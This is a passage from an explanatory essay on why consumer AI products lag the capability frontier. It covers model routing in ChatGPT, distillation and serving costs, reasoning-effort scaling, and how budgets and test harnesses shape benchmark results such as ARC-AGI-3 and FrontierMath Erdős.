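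The broken switch explains only some of the complaints. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes a wave of protest the following weekend, after Altman had announced that GPT-5 would seem smarter. Developers complained about worse performance, and users about losing control. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and produced contradictory answers, though he could not confirm it. Other complaints had little to do with capability. Some people missed an older model they had treated as a friend or therapist, and on 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too reserved.

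OpenAI soon restored much of users' control over model choice. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports that the company planned to show more clearly which model was answering and to make thinking easier to turn on manually. On 12 August, OpenAI added a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and returned GPT-4o to the menu for all paying users.

### How little the average answer depends on the strongest model

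Altman wrote on 10 August that, since GPT-5's launch, the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the post and takes the earlier figures as a sign that people rarely used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* credits the router with the increase. Curiosity in the first days after launch may also have contributed.

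Even after the increase, 93% of free users went through a given day without a reasoning model. To see what that does to an overall impression, let $p$ be the share of answers that come from a reasoning model with score $R$, and let the fast model score $F$. The average is then

$$A=pR+(1-p)F$$

If 7% of answers come from a model that scores 80 and 93% from one that scores 50, the average is 52.1. If the stronger model improves to 90, the average rises only to 52.8. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, again with invented scores.

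| Share of answers from the reasoning model | Average if it scores 80 | Average if it scores 90 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3 | 50.4 | 0.1 |
| 7% | 52.1 | 52.8 | 0.7 |
| 24% | 57.2 | 59.6 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 80 | 90 | 10 |

When the reasoning model's share is 7%, a ten-point improvement in the fast model would add 9.3 points to the average, 13 times as much as the same improvement in the reasoning model. Raising the share from 1% to 7% adds 1.8 points even if neither model improves, and a router failure that cuts it from 7% to zero lowers the average by 2.1 points.

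This makes the average experience a very poor measure of the stronger model. An observer who knew $F$ and $p$ exactly could calculate $R$ from the average, but would have to divide by 0.07, so an error of one point in the average would become an error of about 14 points in the estimate for the reasoning model.

The calculation assumes that both models get equally hard questions. A good router would raise the average by sending the reasoning model the questions on which the fast model is weakest. If the fast model would score 50 over all questions but only 10 on the 7% sent to the reasoning model, the average with routing is 54.9 instead of 52.1. Raising the reasoning model's score on those questions from 80 to 90 still adds only 0.7 points, however well the router picks them, because the effect of an improvement depends on the share of questions that model answers.

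Altman's figures also count users, and the share of answers that come from reasoning models may be quite different. If the 7% each sent as many messages as other users, but only a fifth of those messages reached a reasoning model, the share would be 1.4%. It would be higher if they sent more messages than other users.

### The withdrawal of automatic switching

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic model switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan than Plus. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select Thinking manually. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". The Decoder, relaying a report in Wired, cites an unnamed source who said that the router had reduced daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes the change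 as a way to save money. These explanations could all be true, and none implies that OpenAI was dissatisfied with the reasoning model.

The company released GPT-5.2, which included a stronger reasoning model, on the same day. If free users went back to choosing reasoning as rarely as they had before August, many of their harder questions would have moved from a reasoning model to a fast one. Their default product could have become worse at those questions while the public frontier advanced.

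People who used ChatGPT without logging in had an even less direct view of GPT-5, because OpenAI did not move them to GPT-5 Instant until 22 October 2025, eleven weeks after GPT-5 launched.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router in December, but in March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a configuration menu. By the end of October 2026, a user's plan mattered more than any automatic choice of model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free and Go users got Luna, a fast and inexpensive model, even when they used the "Think" button for harder questions. Plus subscribers got the stronger GPT-6 Sol and set the amount of thinking themselves. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, was available in ordinary chats only through the "Pro" option on more expensive plans, so free users could not test it there.

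### Questions too easy to show a difference

Even users who always get the strongest model may not notice when it improves, because most everyday questions are too easy to show the difference between strong models. In December 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI was increasingly finding that improvements to its models mattered little to the average ChatGPT user. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), which relays the report, gives examples of everyday questions, such as what movie to watch or who the oldest president is. Over the same year, the time horizon of the best model METR had tested rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes. Transformer argues that this progress was most visible in coding agents, which most people never use.

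Suppose a new model gives a noticeably better answer to 2% of everyday questions (an invented figure). Someone who tries 20 of them has a 67% chance ($0.98^{20}$) of seeing no difference. If they were 70% confident beforehand that the model had improved, seeing no difference should lower that to 61%. Now suppose they try 20 hard problems instead, and an improved model has a 30% chance of doing noticeably better on each. If the model had improved, the chance of seeing no difference would be less than one in a thousand, so seeing none would be almost conclusive evidence against an improvement.

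User satisfaction can also rise without any gain in capability. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to improve its tone, relevance and conversational flow, and said that problems with these qualities don't always show up in benchmarks.

### Choosing the model by hand

Routing and default settings don't explain a poor result when someone selected the strongest public model and gave it hard problems. From launch day, paying subscribers could pick GPT-5 Thinking from the menu, and developers could use it directly through the API. In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that he was worried about the router and planned to use GPT-5 Thinking by default. The router also can't explain disappointing benchmark results when testers call a model directly.

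Manual selection does not turn a cost-tuned model into a flagship, and the amount of reasoning a setting provides can change. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's standard thinking time on 10 January 2026, it also reduced the "Extended" setting by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February. Subscribers who chose "Extended" during those weeks got less reasoning than the same setting had given them in December.

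## Distillation and smaller models

The strongest model a consumer product offers may still be smaller than the developer could have built. The cost of each answer depends on the model's active parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network that are used to process each token. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, the total cost of answering can exceed the cost of training.

### The cost of serving a large model

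Using a network takes about two operations per active parameter for every token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the developer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which costs roughly twice as much as the prediction itself. For a model with $N$ active parameters, $D$ training tokens and $T$ tokens served to customers,

$$C_{\text{train}}\approx 6ND \qquad\qquad C_{\text{serve}}\approx 2NT$$

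Suppose a developer trains a model with $10^{12}$ active parameters on $1.5\times10^{13}$ tokens. Training takes $9\times10^{25}$ operations, and serving $10^{15}$ tokens takes $2\times10^{27}$, about 22 times as many. A very large company could realistically serve that many tokens, since Google said in July 2025 that its products were processing more than 980 trillion a month. A model a tenth the size, trained on the same data, needs a tenth as many operations for both training and serving.

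If a chip performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour (invented but plausible figures), the large model would cost $125 million to train and $2.8 billion to serve. The small one would cost $12.5 million to train and $280 million to serve. The saving on serving would pay for training the large model 20 times.

Serving a model takes more compute than training it once $T$ exceeds $3D$, whatever the model's size. In this example that is 45 trillion tokens, or less than a day and a half of traffic at Google's rate. A model that only a few hundred researchers use may never process that many tokens, so a developer can reasonably train a model that it could never afford to offer to everyone.

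Operations account for only part of the cost of running a model. A chip also has to read the parameters from memory as it writes, and long conversations take up additional memory. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token but still need memory for all of them. A small model that needs ten times as many tokens to reach an answer saves nothing over a model ten times its size. But small models have an advantage during development, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate an enormous number of attempts.

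### Training a small model for longer

A developer can make up for some of the lost size by training on more data. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated a formula that DeepMind had published in 2022 for the loss, or average prediction error, of a language model:

$$L(N,D)=1.82+\frac{482}{N^{0.348}}+\frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The first term is error that no model can remove. The second shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. A developer gets the lowest loss from a fixed training budget by using roughly 20 tokens per parameter, for example 1.4 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters.

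That recipe leaves out the cost of serving the model to customers. According to the formula, a model with half as many parameters reaches the same loss if it trains on 2.6 times as many tokens. Training then costs 30% more, but serving costs half as much, so the savings cover the extra training cost after about 2.5 trillion served tokens. Popular products easily serve more than that. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

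Extra training data can make up for fewer parameters only up to a point. In the same example, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match the original on any amount of data, because the second term alone would be too large. The threshold depends on the data and the training method, both of which have improved since 2022, but at any given time a model that is shrunk far enough will perform worse than the original.

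### Distillation step by step

Distillation gives a small model better training data by using the outputs of a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean made the method well known in 2015 with *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

The developer first trains the large model, the teacher, and runs it on many inputs. For each possible next token $i$, the teacher computes a score $z_i$, which a formula turns into a probability:

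$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose three tokens have scores of 6, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%, so the student learns little beyond the teacher's first choice. At a temperature of 3, they are 64%, 24% and 12%, so the student also learns which wrong answers are nearly right.

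The developer then trains the student to match these probabilities and, usually, to predict the token that really came next. With $p$ for the student's probabilities and $y$ for the real token, the student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-w)\bigl[-\ln p_y\bigr]+w\,\tau^2\sum_i q_i^{(\tau)}\ln\frac{q_i^{(\tau)}}{p_i^{(\tau)}}$$

The first term penalises giving the real token a low probability, and the second penalises any difference from the teacher. The weight $w$ sets the balance between them. Without the factor $\tau^2$, a high temperature would make the teacher's influence on training very small.

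Hinton and his co-authors tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. On 10,000 test images, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they distilled the large network into the small one, the small network made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single setting that made it underestimate how common 3s were, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

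Developers often train a student language model on text the teacher has written instead of on the teacher's probabilities. Outsiders who can only buy the teacher's answers can do this too, so a rival could use it to copy a model. In another variant, the student writes the answers, and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct them token by token. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared this variant with reinforcement learning on a model of 8 billion parameters. Distillation brought the model to 74.4% on a mathematics competition, compared with 67.6% for reinforcement learning, and took about 1,800 hours of chip time instead of 17,920.

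Those 1,800 hours do not include the time spent training the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) found that distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will serve several students, but not if the developer has to train a teacher for just one student. It also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student when the gap in ability between them is too large. An advance at the frontier therefore doesn't automatically carry over to later, cheaper models.

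### What students keep and lose

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published unusually complete results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most written with the help of its reasoning model R1. The table compares three of them with R1 on two mathematics tests and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
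|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH-500, the easier of the two mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter student is only 4.5 points behind its teacher. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, it is 24 points behind. A user who asks fairly simple questions could mistake the student for the teacher, while one who asks hard questions would find the student much weaker.

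The largest student is smaller than R1 mainly in memory, needing about a twentieth as much because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. It uses nearly as many parameters as R1 for each token, so it saves little computation per token.

The most visible loss in small models is factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly, gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, and the still smaller nano version 11%, according to the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI has not disclosed how it made these models, so the loss may come from their size as much as from any distillation. Web search can supply many of the missing facts.

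### Teachers that stay in the laboratory

A distilled product requires a teacher model, which its developer may never release. The best-documented case is Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta described in April 2025 as the teacher of its new Llama 4 models. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, while Maverick, the stronger of the two students Meta released, had 17 billion. Meta did not release Behemoth, which was still in training.

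However, the unreleased teacher, Behemoth, was not far ahead of Maverick, so it would have been wrong to explain Maverick's weaknesses by assuming a far better teacher. Meta reported that Behemoth scored 73.7% on GPQA Diamond and Maverick 69.8%. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Meta was delaying Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release.

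Other cases depend on unconfirmed reports. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, wrote in December 2024 that Anthropic had finished a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus and was using it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. The next month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that any larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders can't settle such disputes by examining the smaller model, because its quality could come from a strong teacher model or from better data.

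### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Many people had expected the opposite, because each whole-number GPT until then had used roughly 100 times the computation of the one before.

Epoch argued that extra computation at the time improved models most when it went into post-training. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's reasoning, and until then it had spent far less on that stage than on pretraining, so it could increase that spending many times over without raising the total much. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have cost more and taken longer, and competitors were close behind. Epoch concluded that OpenAI had chosen a smaller base model and put more into post-training. Epoch expected the total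 to rise again with GPT-6, once reinforcement learning had become a large expense too.

Epoch's estimate is an inference from outside OpenAI, which has not published either figure. It covers only the final training of the two models, not the experiments that led up to them. If Epoch is right, people were wrong to treat GPT-5 as a test of what 100 times more computation can do, because OpenAI hadn't trained it with that much more. Fourteen months later, OpenAI published data that fit Epoch's account.

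### OpenAI's record of its base models

The data are the log-perplexity scores that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released on 22 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, laboratories usually treat such figures as trade secrets, and the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. The last column of the table converts each score into a typical probability.

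| Base model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | little better than GPT-4 | about 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | roughly 0.82, going by Microsoft's comparison | 44% |
| A later model that Pachocki does not name | about 0.76 | 47% |

A rise from 40% to 47% compounds with each token. Over 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the true text about three million ($e^{15}$) times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

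GPT-6.2 is probably close to the last row. Cotra and Denain put the pace of improvement since February 2026 at 0.156 a year. Nine months at that pace from GPT-4's level gives about 0.79, or a little lower if GPT-5.2 was slightly better than GPT-4. Cotra and Denain leave OpenAI's internal model out of their fit, so the acceleration they measure doesn't depend on a model that nobody outside OpenAI can test.

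For almost three years, then, OpenAI built its main products on base models of similar strength. Even the slow decline that Cotra and Denain find before 2026 comes mostly from the first step. At 0.022 a year, it totals about 0.07 over the whole period, less than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Meanwhile, the products improved a great deal. The best GPT-4 system in the original GPQA paper of 2023 answered 39% of its science questions correctly, while OpenAI reported 92.4% for GPT-5.2 on the Diamond subset. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% and its immediate predecessor 17.6%.

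Post-training and longer reasoning account for most of that difference. OpenAI's first small reasoning model, o1-mini, released in September 2024, scores 136.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and GPT-5, released eleven months later, scores 150. Models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year.

GPT-4.5 is an exception to this flat stretch, since its base model is about as good as that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI had therefore trained a clearly better base model by February 2025, then built its products on weaker ones until at least December 2025. OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 publicly, at a high price and to a lukewarm reception. Still, anyone who judged OpenAI's pretraining ability by the models behind ChatGPT in late 2025 would have underestimated it by about a year.

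Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the disclosure as evidence that pretraining still works. The later part of the series supports him, and GPT-4.5 suggests that larger models would have helped earlier as well. The flat line doesn't mean that pretraining research had stopped, because OpenAI may have used better methods to match GPT-4 with a much smaller network. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes, but its prices are consistent with this. It charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at launch and $1.75 for GPT-5.2. Better chips and competition also lower prices, so the drop doesn't show how much smaller the model was.

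### What log-perplexity leaves out

Pachocki proposed the measure for a different purpose, which is to get developers to agree on levels of log-perplexity that none of them will pass until their ability to monitor AI has improved. OpenAI expects new "transformative capabilities" somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, though it doesn't know which ones. A model at 0.76 would be about five or six months from that range at the pace of progress since February, or about three years from it at the pace of the three years before.

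The test's greatest weakness as a guide to products is that it doesn't count the benefit of reasoning before an answer, which Pachocki acknowledges. It also covers only code, so a developer that shifts its training data towards code will improve its score without necessarily making the model better at anything else. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. The same problem could affect later comparisons to a lesser degree, particularly as coding has become a larger part of the business.

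The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have made the flat stretch look flatter than it was. If a tokenizer splits text into fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict. Suppose a file becomes 250 tokens under the old tokenizer and 225 under the new one. A model as good as GPT-4 would then score 1.01 instead of 0.91, so a later model that scores 0.91 has improved. If the chart doesn't already correct for this, correcting for a difference of that size could reduce the 2026 acceleration from seven times the earlier pace to perhaps two or three times. The effect on OpenAI's code may be much smaller.

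Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests that laboratories compare bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text instead of by the number of tokens:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}$$

Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it had the same test set and uses the same tokenizer. No such figures exist for Anthropic or Google. According to thezvi, Anthropic may not be able to publish any before mid-December because of legal restrictions following its recent stock-market listing.

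The small test set makes the absolute scores less certain, but it matters less for comparisons, because all the models predict the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample affects them all. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

It is unclear how closely the score follows ability. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics once the company moved to a model that scored about 0.76. Thezvi objects that this doesn't show that the lower score was the cause, since many other things were improving at the same time. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Pachocki also says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

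No one knows how low the score can go either, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 37% of the avoidable error if a perfect model would score 0.50, but 71% if it would score 0.70. As models approach the lowest possible score, the curve will flatten even if their abilities keep growing, and outsiders could easily mistake this for a stall.

### How much a small model's size can excuse

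Small models sometimes come close to the flagship or beat it. OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, and o4-mini cost about a ninth as much per token. OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored 92.7% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and o3 scored 88.9%. On GPQA Diamond, o3 led by 83.3% to 81.4%. Two months later OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, making it less than twice as expensive as o4-mini. Price differences are therefore at best a rough guide to differences in size.

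On SimpleQA the result was very different. There o3 answered 54% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 24%. From these two figures one can work out how little a small model's failure reveals. Of the 76% of questions that o4-mini got wrong, o3 must have answered at least

$$\frac{0.54-0.24}{0.76}\approx 39\%$$

correctly, even if it also answered every question that o4-mini got right. A user who watched o4-mini fail on an obscure fact still had good reason to think that a better public model knew the answer.

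The same user could not have blamed the model's size for a failure at competition mathematics, where the smaller model was at least as good as the larger one. A product's size is a good explanation for gaps in its knowledge and, going by DeepSeek's results, for failures on problems that are hard for a model of its size. It is a weaker explanation when a new small model fails at something earlier small models could do.

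## Limits on computation per answer and per user

A developer can also save computation without changing the model. It can limit how much the model computes before it answers, which makes some answers worse and lowers the model's score in any test run at that setting. Or it can limit who may use the model and how often. This doesn't change the quality of the answers or the model's score, but it pushes people onto weaker models and can keep the strongest ones off the market.

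### How scores rise with reasoning effort

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so more effort mostly means more tokens. A tester can also run the model many times on one question and combine the results. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has tried to work out how much this extra computation buys, starting from the charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first full reasoning model. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, finds that 100 times more computation per answer raised o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%, and that various other models and benchmarks show a similar slope. In that middle range, the score in percentage points is roughly

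$$S(C)\approx S_0+30\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_0}$$

where $C$ is the computation per answer and $S_0$ is the score at some starting level $C_0$. Ten times the computation adds about 30 points, and twice the computation adds about 9.

OpenAI's chart of o1's results shows a straight line, but its horizontal axis is logarithmic. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, also by Ord, warns that many people misread such charts. Each equal step to the right multiplies the cost, so the straight line means that every further 30 points makes an answer ten times as expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer costs 1 cent at the 20% level. It then costs 10 cents at 50% and $1 at 80%. For a company that answers a billion questions a day, those levels cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion a day. Such a company will set its default low on the curve even if it knows how to get the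 higher score.

The formula is only a rule of thumb. No score can pass 100%, and some models stop improving well before that. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains from longer reasoning typically level off. The formula also describes tests that require a lot of reasoning, and extra reasoning does little for a question the model can already answer.

Ord also argues, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that reinforcement learning has helped mainly by teaching models to make good use of much longer reasoning, and has improved answers of a fixed length by less. If so, a developer that releases a new reasoning model but keeps its answers short gives users only the smaller part of the improvement. He also estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation per answer. Developers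 would then have to rely increasingly on using more computation per answer, and the difference between low-computation and high-computation settings should grow.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* suggests that returns to reinforcement learning may be higher than Ord thinks, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a result that takes 100 times the normal budget today would fit within the normal budget in two to three years. Epoch adds that part of the fall may be an artefact of benchmarks, because distilled models do disproportionately well on them.

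A model can run up a high bill because the task is large, rather than because it is spending heavily to make up for a lack of ability. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains from spending a larger share of what a human would cost. Suppose a model can do a programmer's $4,000 job for $200. That is 5% of the human cost, the same share as doing a $40 job for $2. A subscription that cuts the model off after $5 allows only the small job, and a user could easily conclude that the model can't handle long tasks.

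### The o3 preview and the released o3

OpenAI showed an early version of its o3 model in December 2024 and released o3 the following April. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of abstract puzzle tests, scored both versions on the first test, ARC-AGI-1. The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

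| Version | Setting | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% | Not reported |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% | Not reported |

The preview's costs are rough estimates. ARC Prize has revised them twice and now bases them on the price of a later product, o3-pro, so they don't show what OpenAI spent. For the released model, ARC Prize gives costs only on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where the model cost $2.52 a puzzle at medium effort. ARC Prize paid people about $5 for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

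The published token counts work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both of the preview's settings, so OpenAI used the extra computation for more attempts, not longer reasoning. Using 172 times the computation raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase, far below Ord's 30. Most of the preview's success came from the first six attempts, not from the much larger budget behind the $4,560 figure.

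The released model scored 23 points less than the cheaper of the two preview runs. By Ord's rule, a sixfold cut in computation would be enough to explain that drop, and OpenAI did tell ARC Prize that the released o3 couldn't use as much computation as the preview had. But OpenAI also confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, which could process images and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, and it did not train the released model on them directly. ARC Prize had not tested a preview without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each change contributed to the drop.

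At its highest effort setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier. Even a customer who chose the most expensive setting could not reliably see what the model would do with more time. On puzzles that both settings solved, high effort consistently used more tokens than medium effort.

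A person who tested the best model on sale in April 2025 would therefore have put the frontier on this benchmark at 53%, although a model had scored 76% four months earlier. The special training makes the 76% a poor guide to other kinds of task, but the frontier on tasks like these was still at least that high.

### A fixed budget for unsolved mathematics

A more recent test shows how a spending limit can determine whether a model appears to have an ability at all. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems on a website he runs. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation at list prices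 and 72 hours of working time.

According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. With a limit of $200 per problem, it would have scored zero in that run, and the test would have shown no difference between the five models.

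Epoch then gave the same model more attempts, many with larger budgets and some with different supporting software. Astra solved three more problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have stopped each of those attempts before it finished. Luck also affected the results. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of three on average will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so Astra may sometimes be able to solve other problems in the set.

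More spending didn't help with most of the problems, however. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, against about $20,000 for the benchmark run, and raised the number of solved problems from two to five. Epoch made 172 attempts on the other problems, and none succeeded. These attempts did not follow a fixed protocol, so they don't measure how the number of solutions would grow with the budget. They do suggest that at this level of difficulty, the model's ability limited the results more than the budget did.

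The Lean requirement also uses part of the budget, so a model could find the right idea and still run out of money while translating it. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, about distances between points, its written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that Epoch keeps up to date. Many of the solutions came from a batch of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. An estimate of AI's limit in September based on the 3% score would have needed revision within weeks. A better model, a larger budget or both could explain the difference. When Epoch launched the benchmark, it complained that AI companies disclose little about how they get their best mathematical results.

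### The same model under two test setups

Money and time don't fully determine a result either, because a model also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, the newest test in ARC Prize's series, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, ARC Prize published two very different results for it. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. (A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.)

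The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, it keeps only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses a long conversation into a summary when space runs out.

OpenAI had described the effect two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games. After each action, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from its brief notes and a record of its moves. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped its oldest part. With retained reasoning and summaries, the score rose to 38.3%, and Sol used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

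OpenAI uses these settings in ChatGPT and Codex. In this case, the test understated what a paying customer could get. The usual worry is the opposite, that laboratories test their models under better conditions than customers get.

The results also complicate the idea that higher effort is a more expensive choice.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
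| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort cost about half as much as no reasoning, probably because reasoning helps the model work out a game and finish it in fewer moves. A developer that tries to save money on each answer may therefore spend more on the whole task. In the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference to the score. Astra with no reasoning there scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

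Astra's 99.9% is the right figure for the capability frontier, but comparing two models requires the same harness for both. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% Sol had scored in the Standard harness. This made the gap look like 92 points. In the Standard harness it was 55, which is still a very large improvement, and the other 37 points came from the change of harness.

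### Dividing capacity among users

A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among its users. If $U$ people each ask $m$ questions a day and each answer takes $c$ units of computation, the company needs

$$K=U\times m\times c$$

units a day. When demand passes what the chips can supply, the company has to reduce one of the three factors until it can add more. GPT-5's launch put OpenAI in this position. Altman told reporters that traffic to the company's API had doubled within 48 hours and that computing capacity was now holding it back, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). If OpenAI had met a doubling of demand by halving $c$, Ord's rule implies a loss of about 9 points on a test that depends on reasoning. If it had halved $m$, every answer would have been as good as before, but users would have run out of messages sooner.

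Companies often reduce $m$ for the models that cost most to run. OpenAI at first let Plus subscribers select GPT-5 Thinking for 200 messages a week, but raised the limit to 3,000 within a week of the launch. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* lists the increase among several reversals OpenAI made after the backlash. Anthropic, by contrast, added weekly limits for Claude subscribers at the end of August 2025, after some of them had kept its coding agent running around the clock. It said it expected fewer than 5% of subscribers to notice.

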